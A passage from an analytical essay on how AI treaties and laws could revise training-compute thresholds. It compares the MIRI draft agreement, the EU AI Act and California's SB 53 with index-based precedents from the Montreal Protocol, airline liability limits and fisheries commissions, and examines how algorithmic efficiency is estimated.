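The theory supports a standing body less strongly, though. A treaty with a formula and an expiry date would also give states a chance to reopen the terms. And the winning state in the example agrees to share its gains because the treaty ends if it doesn't. If the old number instead stays in force while the parties talk, the state that benefits from it can reject every proposal.

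### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft of November 2025 has a severe form of this problem, even though it empowers its officials to act unusually quickly. Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The Council sets policy and appoints the Director-General for four years. The technical body coordinates verification and proposes changes to the technical definitions. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because they thought the agreement could respond faster if fewer states had to approve a change.

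Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval. The technical body can propose changes to these thresholds, and either Council member can veto any change.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a FLOP threshold, the size at which states must declare a chip cluster, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it unanimously.

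One member can therefore undo a tightening. Suppose researchers find a method that makes a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and on 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23. One government wants to keep the cut, but the other declines to approve it because a company in its country was about to start a run of 8 × 10^23. After thirty days, the threshold returns to 10^24. The objecting government may be able to end the cut even sooner, since a separate clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft leaves it unclear whether that veto applies during the thirty days. Article III also has no rule on whether the Director-General could issue the same cut again on the thirty-first day.

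Neither state can change the ceiling alone, so it stays where it is whenever they disagree. As long as algorithmic efficiency is rising, that deadlock benefits whichever government wants to train more capable models.

Another provision of Article IV undoes much of the damage. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the training site, so either government can stop a run in that range whatever the ceiling. When the ban returns to 10^24, the company with the 8 × 10^23 run still needs approval from the government that wanted the cut. The serious weakness is that smaller runs need no approval, even if better methods were to make runs of 5 × 10^21 FLOP dangerous. The Director-General would have to lower the monitoring threshold to cover them, and one Council member could reverse that after thirty days.

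#### What the monitored runs reveal

The runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are also the technical body's main source of evidence. Before a run begins, the state concerned reports the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During the run, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. Afterwards, it can ask for the finished model, which its staff can evaluate.

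The body can estimate algorithmic efficiency directly from those records. If a run of 10^23 FLOP matches the test scores of a model that needed 3 × 10^23 a year earlier, efficiency on those tests has tripled, and the body has grounds to propose a ceiling near 3.3 × 10^23. But it can also look at what improved, and if the newer model is better only at translation and not at biology or hacking, it can leave the ceiling alone, where an efficiency index would have lowered it.

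Scher and colleagues are right to claim only that monitoring would keep the body "somewhat" up to date. The monitored developers use approved methods, so the body would learn little from their runs about a better method that somebody is developing in secret. The body would also have to extrapolate to estimate what models above the ceiling could do.

The draft's numbers depend on one another, which is another reason to leave revision to a body. The draft lets clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips stay outside the declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so nobody could easily use an undeclared cluster for a banned run. If a formula cut the monitoring threshold tenfold, to 10^21, the same cluster would reach it in less than 18 hours, and inspectors would have little chance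 of noticing. Somebody would then need to lower the limit on cluster size too, which gets harder as clusters shrink because small ones are difficult to find. The Director-General can change both numbers together and take that difficulty into account.

#### Fifteen votes instead of two

Another version of the draft removes the single-state veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the Council fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two-year terms. Urgent changes still lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The members first try to reach consensus, but if they haven't after 24 hours, they decide by a majority of those voting. Eight votes can therefore keep a cut in force if all fifteen members vote, or six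 if only the minimum of ten attend and all vote.

Under these rules neither the United States nor China could reverse a tightening alone. But the other members could also outvote both of them on a matter each considers vital to its security, and this might keep them from joining. This is a problem for anyone who favors a body for its flexibility but also wants a strict treaty. A powerful state will prefer a threshold that it can reopen and others cannot, and if every powerful state can block the others from reopening thresholds, the body will find it hard to tighten any of them.

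### The European Union's review

The EU's threshold has still not changed, even though no single government can veto a change. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments vote. Either institution can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both announce early that they won't object.

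Stopping a Commission act is difficult. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent. The Council needs at least 72% of the governments (20 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so they would need many allies. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and is then extended automatically for the same period unless one of them opposes this.

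Once adopted, a new threshold should therefore take at most about six months to clear the objection stage. The delay so far has come before adoption. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and it planned to brief governments on 18 September at a meeting of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

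The European Commission's list of Board meetings shows none on that date, and the next one took place on 24 October. Whatever governments learned that autumn, no amendment followed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The top priority was a measure on the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, so it planned to review the threshold while putting off the broader question of what the threshold should represent.

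By April it had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported, although the rules were due to become enforceable in August. In September, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, still treated 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force. He expected hundreds of models to pass it in the next few years and said it needed to be reviewed, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk's summary mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold.

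There is no sign that the Commission had adopted an amendment by late November 2026. Even if it adopted one in December, the three-month objection period would normally have run into 2027, so the original number almost certainly still applied at the end of 2026.

The Commission has not raised the threshold, which counts against leaving revision to a body. The Commission has a legal duty to act, a procedure that is hard to block, and pressure from the EU's two largest member states. Many of the experts and governments involved also wanted to move in the same direction. A threshold set relative to the frontier would have risen without anyone making it a priority.

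In the Commission's defence, the legislators never settled what the threshold was for, and a formula written in 2024 for the wrong purpose would by now have moved the threshold a long way in the wrong direction. An old threshold that catches too many models mostly wastes regulators' and companies' time, which the Commission may reasonably consider tolerable while it decides. But this defence gets weaker with each year the Commission goes without deciding.

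### California's annual advice

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold in its definition of a frontier model. The department cannot change the definitions itself. Under the statute, the definition should cover models at the frontier of AI development, whereas the EU left the question of purpose open.

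The department must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and look at similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell developers before they begin training whether the law will cover them. This is close to what Arnold and Bernardo recommended, except that the department can't make changes at all, while they wanted an updater that could also make changes quickly between the regular reviews.

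After the department reports, a legislator must introduce a bill, both chambers must pass it and the governor must sign it. Ordinary California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. A recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each chamber agreed to treat the bill as urgent.

A year's lag does limited harm in a law that mainly requires transparency. The annual report also puts some pressure on the legislature that the Commission doesn't face, because the public can see when the legislature ignores its own department's advice. California has made sure that somebody will notice when the threshold is out of date, but it has left the correction to the legislature, the slowest of the available institutions.

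### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The best evidence that a body can act quickly comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can speed up the cuts in a substance the treaty already controls by adopting an adjustment. To add a new substance, they need an amendment, which, unlike an adjustment, binds only the states that ratify it.

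A party has to propose an adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The decision binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. A government that won't accept the result has to leave the treaty, which takes a year's notice. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has good reason to compromise.

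The main adjustments changed the timetables a great deal. Except in the last row, the dates apply to developed countries and exclude small exempted uses.

| Adjustment adopted | Substances | Previous timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Original CFCs (refrigerants, aerosol propellants) | Cut by half from 1998 | End by 2000 |
| London, June 1990 | Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 |
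| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Original CFCs | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Halons | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | Freeze from 1995 | End by 2010 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide | End by 2010 | End by 2005 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | HCFCs (substitutes for CFCs), developing countries | Freeze from 2016, end by 2040 | Freeze from 2013, end by 2030 apart from some servicing |

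The 1987 treaty was in effect a preset schedule. Its drafters planned to cut CFCs by 20% from July 1993 and by half from 1998. They did not yet know for certain that CFCs were causing the ozone hole that British scientists had reported over Antarctica in 1985. Measurements soon confirmed it, and in November 1992, before the first cut was due, the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 1996. If the parties had been unable to revise the schedule, developed countries could have kept using half as much CFC as before.

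The London adjustments became binding about eight months after adoption, and the Copenhagen adjustments about ten months after. Including the six months' notice before adoption, the procedure took about fourteen to sixteen months from proposal to binding rule. A large treaty can therefore revise its numbers within a useful time, though AI thresholds may go out of date faster than that.

Several things made the task easier than it would be for AI. Scientific and technical panels assessed the evidence at least every four years, which gave the parties a common account of what was happening. Chemical companies were developing substitutes and could profit from a ban on the older products. From 1990, the parties also had a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The adjustments in the table all tightened the rules, whereas the governments discussing AI thresholds disagree about whether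 to raise or lower them. Frontier AI companies also have no obvious substitute for large training runs.

An AI treaty could still copy the voting rule, with the leading AI states in one group and everyone else in the other. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would again have a veto. If it contained five states, three could bind the other two, provided the rest of the parties agreed.

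Drafters would also have to decide which changes should go through the fast procedure. The Montreal parties needed an amendment to control HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate. They adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022. The parties can, however, revise a substance's ozone-depleting potential, a weight for how much damage a given mass does, without waiting for ratification. They use the same procedure as for the timetables. An AI treaty could likewise allow quick changes to how much post-training counts towards total compute, or to how inspectors count operations at different levels of numerical precision. If the fast procedure covered only the FLOP number, a change in training methods could make that number useless as a measure, and the body would have no quick way to change how compute is counted.

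## The case for a formula that a body can override

Drafters can let a formula set the threshold each year and give a body the power to override the result. *Adaptive Regulation*, a 2019 working paper by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, regulation scholars at Duke University, distinguishes discretionary from automatic adaptive regulation. In the discretionary kind, officials plan to collect new information and review a rule, and then decide whether to change it, as with the EU's review of its compute threshold. In the automatic kind, the rule specifies in advance how certain information will change it, as with an efficiency index. A formula with an override is automatic in most years, and discretionary only when the body steps in.

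An economic model gives some support to dividing the work this way. *Environmental Regulation with Innovation and Learning*, by Nori Tarui and Stephen Polasky, compares a regulator who updates a pollution rule after learning more about the damage with one who commits to never changing it. When uncertainty is low, commitment works better, because a firm that expects an update distorts its investments to influence it. When uncertainty is high, the benefit of using new information outweighs the harm from this distortion. The parallel with an index is loose, because an index does change the threshold, but the model suggests that a body should keep its discretion for big surprises.

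### Who has to win the vote

The default, the result that applies if the parties don't reach agreement, determines which side has to gather enough votes. Suppose 15 of a treaty's 40 parties want this year's update, 10 oppose it, and the other 15 don't care enough to send their delegates instructions. If the update needs approval from two-thirds of the parties, it needs 27 votes and fails with 15. If it takes effect unless a majority objects, the opponents need 21 votes and have only 10, so it passes. The outcomes differ because the indifferent governments in effect count against the update under the first rule and for it under the second.

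The same default keeps a bad update in force, since whoever notices the mistake has to find 21 governments willing to act. Drafters should therefore choose the default that does less harm during a deadlock. For a ban meant to control a fixed level of capability, even a rough formula is probably safer than keeping the old threshold, while the threshold for a reporting duty can usually go a few years without an update.

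### Four ways to combine them

| Design | Result if the parties can't agree | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Index with a majority veto | The formula's number | Block the number |
| Bounded index | The formula's number, within fixed limits | Go beyond the limits |
| Index that triggers a review | The old number | Choose a new number |
| Decision with a deadline | The formula's number, once the deadline passes | Choose a different number before the deadline |

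A majority veto changes only who has to assemble the votes. The drafters still have to specify what happens after a veto. If the old threshold stays in force, opponents of an update gain by blocking it even when they have nothing better to propose.

A bounded index has a floor, a ceiling and a maximum step, which limit the damage from a bad measurement. Depending on its wording, the maximum step either delays a large change or permanently loses part of it. Suppose efficiency rises by factors of 10, 1.5 and 2 in three successive years, 30 in total, and the threshold may not fall by more than a factor of three in a year. If the formula applies each year's gain to the previous threshold, the threshold falls by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 over the three years and stays more than three times too high. If the formula instead uses the total gain since the base year, the cumulative fall is a factor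 of 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three, and the threshold can catch up in the fourth.

An index can also be used only to trigger a review. A treaty might require the body to meet within 90 days whenever efficiency has doubled since its last decision. This puts the question on the agenda but doesn't help with deadlock. American experience with reviews is discouraging. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) report that every president since the 1970s has called for agencies to re-examine their old rules, but progress has been slow. They blame this partly on assigning reviews to institutions that don't suit their purpose.

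With a deadline, the body decides first and the formula applies only if it fails. Suppose one government wants to keep a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, another wants 10^23, and the formula gives 3 × 10^23. If deadlock preserved the old number, the first government could get everything it wanted by refusing to agree. With the deadline, refusing gets it 3 × 10^23, so it has a reason to bargain. (An emergency cut under the MIRI draft's thirty-day power lapses into the old threshold, which rewards the government that refuses.)

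### Airline liability since 1999

The 1999 Montreal Convention governs what airlines owe passengers and cargo owners on international flights. Under Article 24, the limits on these amounts rise with an inflation index unless a majority of the member countries vetoes the change. The treaty states the limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of major currencies. One SDR was worth $1.35 in September 2024.

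Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, calculates how much consumer prices have risen since the last revision. It uses a weighted average for the states whose currencies make up the SDR. If the rise exceeds 10%, ICAO notifies the parties of higher limits, which take effect six months later. If a majority of all the parties register disapproval within three months, the new limits don't take effect and the matter goes to a meeting of the parties. If prices have risen more than 30%, a third of the parties can demand a revision before the five years are up.

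ICAO announced the latest revision on 28 June 2024. It took the price data from a public IMF database, according to its letter to governments, which the airlines' trade association circulated (IATA, 2024). Inflation since the previous revision was 17.9%. The treaty had 140 parties, so 71 would have had to object to block the revision. That did not happen, and the new limits took effect on 28 December, six months after the notice. ICAO lists them in *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024).

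| Liability for | Original limit (SDRs) | From December 2009 | From December 2019 | From December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, per passenger | 100,000 | 113,100 | 128,821 | 151,880 |
| Delay, per passenger | 4,150 | 4,694 | 5,346 | 6,303 |
| Baggage, per passenger | 1,000 | 1,131 | 1,288 | 1,519 |
| Cargo, per kilogram | 17 | 19 | 22 | 26 |

The figure for death or injury is itself a threshold. The law firm HFW points out that above it, an airline can defend itself by proving that it was not negligent.

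ICAO counts 2024 as the fourth review. Only three of the four led to a revision, because inflation had not reached the required 10% by 2014. The 2019 revision covered the full ten years since 2009, so it included the increase that had been too small to trigger a revision in 2014.

The parties avoided the procedure of the older Warsaw system, which required governments to negotiate and ratify a new protocol each time they wanted higher limits. They signed one in 1955 that took effect in 1963, and another in 1971 that never took effect.

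Airline liability is an easy case, however, because national statistical offices already publish the price data for other reasons, and a 17.9% increase that only keeps up with inflation costs a well-insured airline little. The record shows that states will accept a binding number by staying silent, but we can't tell from it how the procedure would hold up if a powerful government badly wanted to stop a revision.

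### The southern bluefin tuna formula

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has used a formula in much harder conditions. Its members include Japan, Australia and Indonesia, and the fish is so valuable that by 2010 they had overfished it to about 5% of its original breeding stock. For almost a decade they could not agree on a total catch because the state of the stock was so uncertain (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010, *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*). In 2002 the commission began to develop a management procedure, a formula that turns monitoring data into a catch limit. It adopted one in 2005 but never used it, because evidence soon emerged that fleets might have caught far more than their governments had reported, and the scientists had to start again almost from the beginning.

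#### Testing the formula before using it

The scientists tested candidate formulas on computer models of the tuna stock that ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. In each simulation, the model produced imperfect survey data, like the data real scientists collect. The candidate formula turned the data into a catch limit, the simulated fleet fished, and the stock grew or shrank before the next round. The scientists compared the formulas on total catch, how much the limit changed between rounds, and whether the stock collapsed.

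In 2011 the commission adopted the winner, the Bali Procedure. Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2016), in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*, call it the first comprehensively tested formula for an internationally managed tuna stock. (Some of them helped design it.)

The commission replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure in 2019, after its scientists tested four candidates. CCSBT's *Report of the 24th Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2019) describes how they chose. They tuned every candidate to give the stock a 50% chance of reaching 30% of its original size by 2035, so the comparison would be fair. They also tried maximum steps of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tonnes. The smallest brought no benefit and the largest made the limit less stable, so they kept the older formula's 3,000 tonnes. The winning candidate was best or equal best on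 six of seven criteria.

Drafters of an AI formula could test it in a similar way on invented histories of AI progress, including one where efficiency jumps tenfold in a year and one where it stalls. They have no equivalent of fish biology for judging which histories are plausible, so a good result would be weaker evidence than it is for fisheries, but a bad result would still be a reason to discard the formula.

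#### How the formula works

The Cape Town Procedure calculates a new limit every three years:

New limit = current limit × (1 + a + b) × c

Here *a* depends on how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing, and *b* depends on the trend in the number of adults, which scientists estimate by finding close relatives in genetic samples. The multiplier *c* depends on the number of two-year-olds, which scientists estimate by taking tissue from young fish and looking for the same DNA in the next year's catch.

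CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) sets out the latest calculation. The longline index averaged 1.99 over four years, above the 1.42 at which the formula starts to raise the limit, so a = 0.9 × (1.99 / 1.42 − 1) ≈ 0.361. The adult trend added b ≈ 0.008. There were about 1.83 million two-year-olds, within the range where c stays at 1. Together these would have raised the limit of 20,647 tonnes by 37%, or 7,633 tonnes. The maximum step limited the increase to 3,000 tonnes, so the limit for 2027 to 2029 is 23,647 tonnes a year.

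#### When the commission can depart from it

CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) requires the commission to base the limit on the formula unless it "decides otherwise" based on information that the formula doesn't include. The commission decides by unanimity, so one member cannot make it depart from the formula. The commission also has to adopt the formula's limit formally, so a member could still refuse to approve it, but that member would be going back on a resolution it had agreed to.

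The scientific committee checks for "exceptional circumstances" every year. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* gives examples such as missing data, important new knowledge about the stock, or a measurement outside the 95% range from the simulations. The committee then judges how serious the problem is and recommends what to do. It can treat the formula's result as a maximum if the limit might be too high, or as a minimum if it might be too low. The metarules forbid "tinkering", meaning small adjustments to a result that somebody dislikes.

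Scientists have found exceptional circumstances in several years without recommending a different limit. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish. The committee kept the limit because the formula had worked in simulations with low numbers, and asked for more analysis. In 2026 the longline index was so high that it again counted as exceptional. The committee judged the risk to the stock to be low, and CCSBT members kept the limit of 23,647 tonnes.

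#### The stock's recovery

| Year | Stock as a share of its original size | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5% | 9,449 |
| 2013 | 9% | 10,949 |
| 2016 | 13% | 14,647 |
| 2018 | 17% | 17,647 |
| 2020 | about 20% | 17,647 |
| 2023 | 23% | 17,647 |
| 2026 | 28% | 20,647 |

The scientists changed how they measure the stock over that time, and their 2026 estimate ranges from 21% to 37%, but the stock is clearly growing. They now expect it to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early.

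The formula deserves only part of the credit, because the members had already cut the limit by about a fifth in 2009, two years before adopting it. The formula has never lowered the limit, so nobody knows whether the members would accept a large cut from it. It clearly did stop them from raising catches too fast as the fish returned, which is difficult; other fishery commissions have set limits above their scientists' advice. The formula also sets only the total catch. In October 2025 the members were still arguing about national shares, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025).

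### The whaling formula that nobody switched on

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) also agreed on a tested formula but never used it. In 1982 it voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, partly because scientists could not calculate safe limits. Its scientists then spent eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure and using simulations to test how it handled errors in the data and uncertainty about whale populations. The IWC accepted the procedure in 1994. Hammond and Donovan describe the tests as extensive, so weak science does not explain why the IWC never used it.

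The default explains much of this, because the catch limits would stay at zero unless a three-quarters majority of the IWC voted to change them. Members had also agreed to settle an inspection and observation scheme first, according to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*. That scheme was still unfinished in 2000, and by 2006 members accepted that the talks had reached an impasse. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, used a version of the formula to set its own limits.

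Many of the governments opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were, so a better estimate of a safe catch could not change their minds. An AI treaty could have the same problem if some states saw its formula as a route back to large training runs and others wanted a permanent ban. Drafters who want a formula to take effect should set its starting date and agree on inspections in the same treaty, not leave them to later talks.

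### A model clause

A clause for a treaty that bans training above a threshold could borrow the silent default from the airline treaty, and the maximum step and annual check from the tuna commission:

1. On 1 January each year, the threshold becomes 10^24 FLOP divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year, as measured by the technical body the previous September.
2. This calculation may not change the threshold by more than a factor of four in a year, or take it below 10^22 or above 10^25 FLOP.
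3. Before 1 November, the technical body may declare exceptional circumstances if the measurement is missing, if it falls outside the range used to test the formula, or if there is serious evidence of a risk that it does not reflect. The body must publish its reasons and propose another threshold.
4. The parties may adopt that proposal before 15 December. They need a majority of all parties if it is lower than the formula's result, and two-thirds if it is higher. Otherwise the formula's result takes effect.
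5. A threshold adopted under paragraph 4 lasts one year, and later calculations ignore it.

Suppose that 40 states join, and in September of the first year the technical body finds that efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.5. The formula gives 10^24 / 2.5 = 4 × 10^23, which is within the limits in paragraph 2. The body sees nothing exceptional, so the new threshold applies on 1 January. A company that had planned a run of 5 × 10^23, which is above the new threshold, can complain to its government, but states do not vote on the change.

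In the second year efficiency doubles, bringing the total gain to a factor of 5, and the formula gives a threshold of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. In October inspectors discover that a developer used distillation to build a model capable of serious cyberattacks with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency index barely reflects this gain because it averages over many tasks. The technical body declares exceptional circumstances and proposes a threshold of 10^23. Because the proposal is lower than the formula's result, it needs 21 votes. It gets 24, and the ban starts at 10^23 for the next year. If the proposal had failed, the ban would have started at 2 × 10^23, which would have been too high to cover the distilled model but still half the previous threshold.

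The clause's weakness is that an override lapses after a year, when the formula may still set the threshold too high. If efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.6 in that year, the total gain is 8 and the formula gives a threshold of 1.25 × 10^23, which is high enough to let somebody repeat the dangerous run. The technical body would have to declare exceptional circumstances again and win 21 votes again. The one-year limit is meant to push the parties to correct the formula itself when a problem lasts, but if they can't agree on a correction, they will have to vote every year.

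### Does an override bring the politics back?

Critics of overrides think that they lead to yearly votes anyway. Congress, for example, regularly set aside the formula for its own pay. Once governments can easily set a formula aside, companies will lobby them to do it, and Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain problem returns.

Supporters can reply that voting rules make an override difficult. Suppose a government wants to protect a company from a falling threshold. If every change needs two-thirds of the 40 parties, that government can keep the old threshold with only 13 allies. Under the model clause, it needs 26 allies to raise the threshold above the formula's result, and it can't hold the vote until the technical body has declared exceptional circumstances. Similarly, under a measure from ICCAT (2023), members of the Atlantic tuna commission must adopt the formula's catch limits unless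 their scientists identify exceptional circumstances. Under such a rule, a company seeking an override would have to influence the scientists as well as the governments.

But making the formula harder to override also makes its mistakes harder to correct. The model clause addresses this by making it easier to lower the threshold than to raise it, on the view that a ban that is too lax for a year could do more harm than one that is too strict. For a reporting rule, a drafter might reasonably require the same majority to raise or lower the threshold.

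To persuade the United States and China to join, drafters could let each veto overrides. This would do less damage than the vetoes in the MIRI draft, because if the two governments disagreed, the formula's number would take effect and the threshold would keep moving. A government that would rather leave the treaty than accept the formula's result could still threaten to leave to press the others for an override.

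## Whether the index can be measured accurately enough

Under the model clause, a technical body would announce every September how much algorithmic efficiency had risen since the base year. Researchers have to infer efficiency gains from test scores, release dates and estimates of training compute, and their central estimates range from about 2 to about 60 times a year. If a treaty divided its ceiling by the measured gain, the ceiling would depend heavily on which estimate was used, even if everyone involved was honest.

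### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

New models usually have both more compute and better methods than old ones. This makes efficiency hard to measure, because researchers have to work out how much of the improvement came from each.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted ordinary English text. They started from a scaling law:

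L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. L₀ is the error that no model can eliminate, and the other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and each word of data count for more over time, and looked for the rate of increase that best fitted the record. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, so efficiency rises about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency rises between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

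Text prediction is some way from the abilities that a treaty would be about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. They gave each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then split capability into two parts:

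capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the capability that extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. To find it, they compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, and got an average of 0.168. At that rate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. The remainder, b, reflects the quality of the methods and data, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is the factor by which compute would have to grow to add as much capability:

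e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations give gains of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. With error bars, the three estimates range from 1x to 50x. The researchers' central estimate rose to 9x when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

A simpler approach is to pick a score, find the least compute any model has needed to reach it by each date, and draw a line through the points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for a dozen scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. The average yearly fall was almost 60-fold when scores with better data were given more weight. Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis and is also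 the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Why the estimates disagree

These studies partly measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the scores in the later studies also reflect what developers do to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason at length before it answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are the pre-training estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a calculation from the falling price of using models.

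Scher's analysis also distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it. Later developers have an easier job because they know the capability is possible and can train on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance using 3% of the larger model's training compute. Frontier progress is how much more capability new methods get from a given amount of compute than old methods would have. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on how the old methods would have performed if scaled up.

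How fast a treaty's ceiling should fall depends on the treaty's aim. The ceiling has to fall at the catch-up rate if the aim is to stop people from cheaply reproducing a dangerous model that already exists. It should follow the frontier rate if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model more capable than any that exists, since developers have no stronger model to copy.

The data are also limited, because developers often keep their training compute secret, and drawing a line through the models that used the least compute gives great weight to a few unusual ones. At one of the scores in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, efficiency appears to rise about 30,000-fold a year. The line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later, apparently with far less,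 and training methods are very unlikely to have improved that much in a week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so a treaty that used this method should at least use the median.

#### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate may be the wrong kind of number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and compared them. The transformer (the design behind current language models) had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with the size of the run. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

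Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year, by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend level of compute for notable models in 2023. (The largest runs that year used far more.) They attribute 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20 times. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation is very bold, since the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions reach to 10^23.

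If gains do depend on scale, a body enforcing a ban on large runs has trouble measuring the gain for those runs. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 in runs of 10^22 FLOP and by a factor of 10 in runs of 10^24. If the ceiling is meant to exclude what base-year methods could do with 10^24 FLOP, it should fall to 10^23. But the body may have tested the method only in small runs, because large ones are illegal or nearly so. It would then measure a gain of 3 and set the ceiling at 3.3 × 10^23.

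The treaty would also have to name the method that progress is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, a modern type of transformer. Their efficiency grows 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Both figures are correct, so "the gain since the base year" has no definite meaning until the drafters choose which method to compare against.

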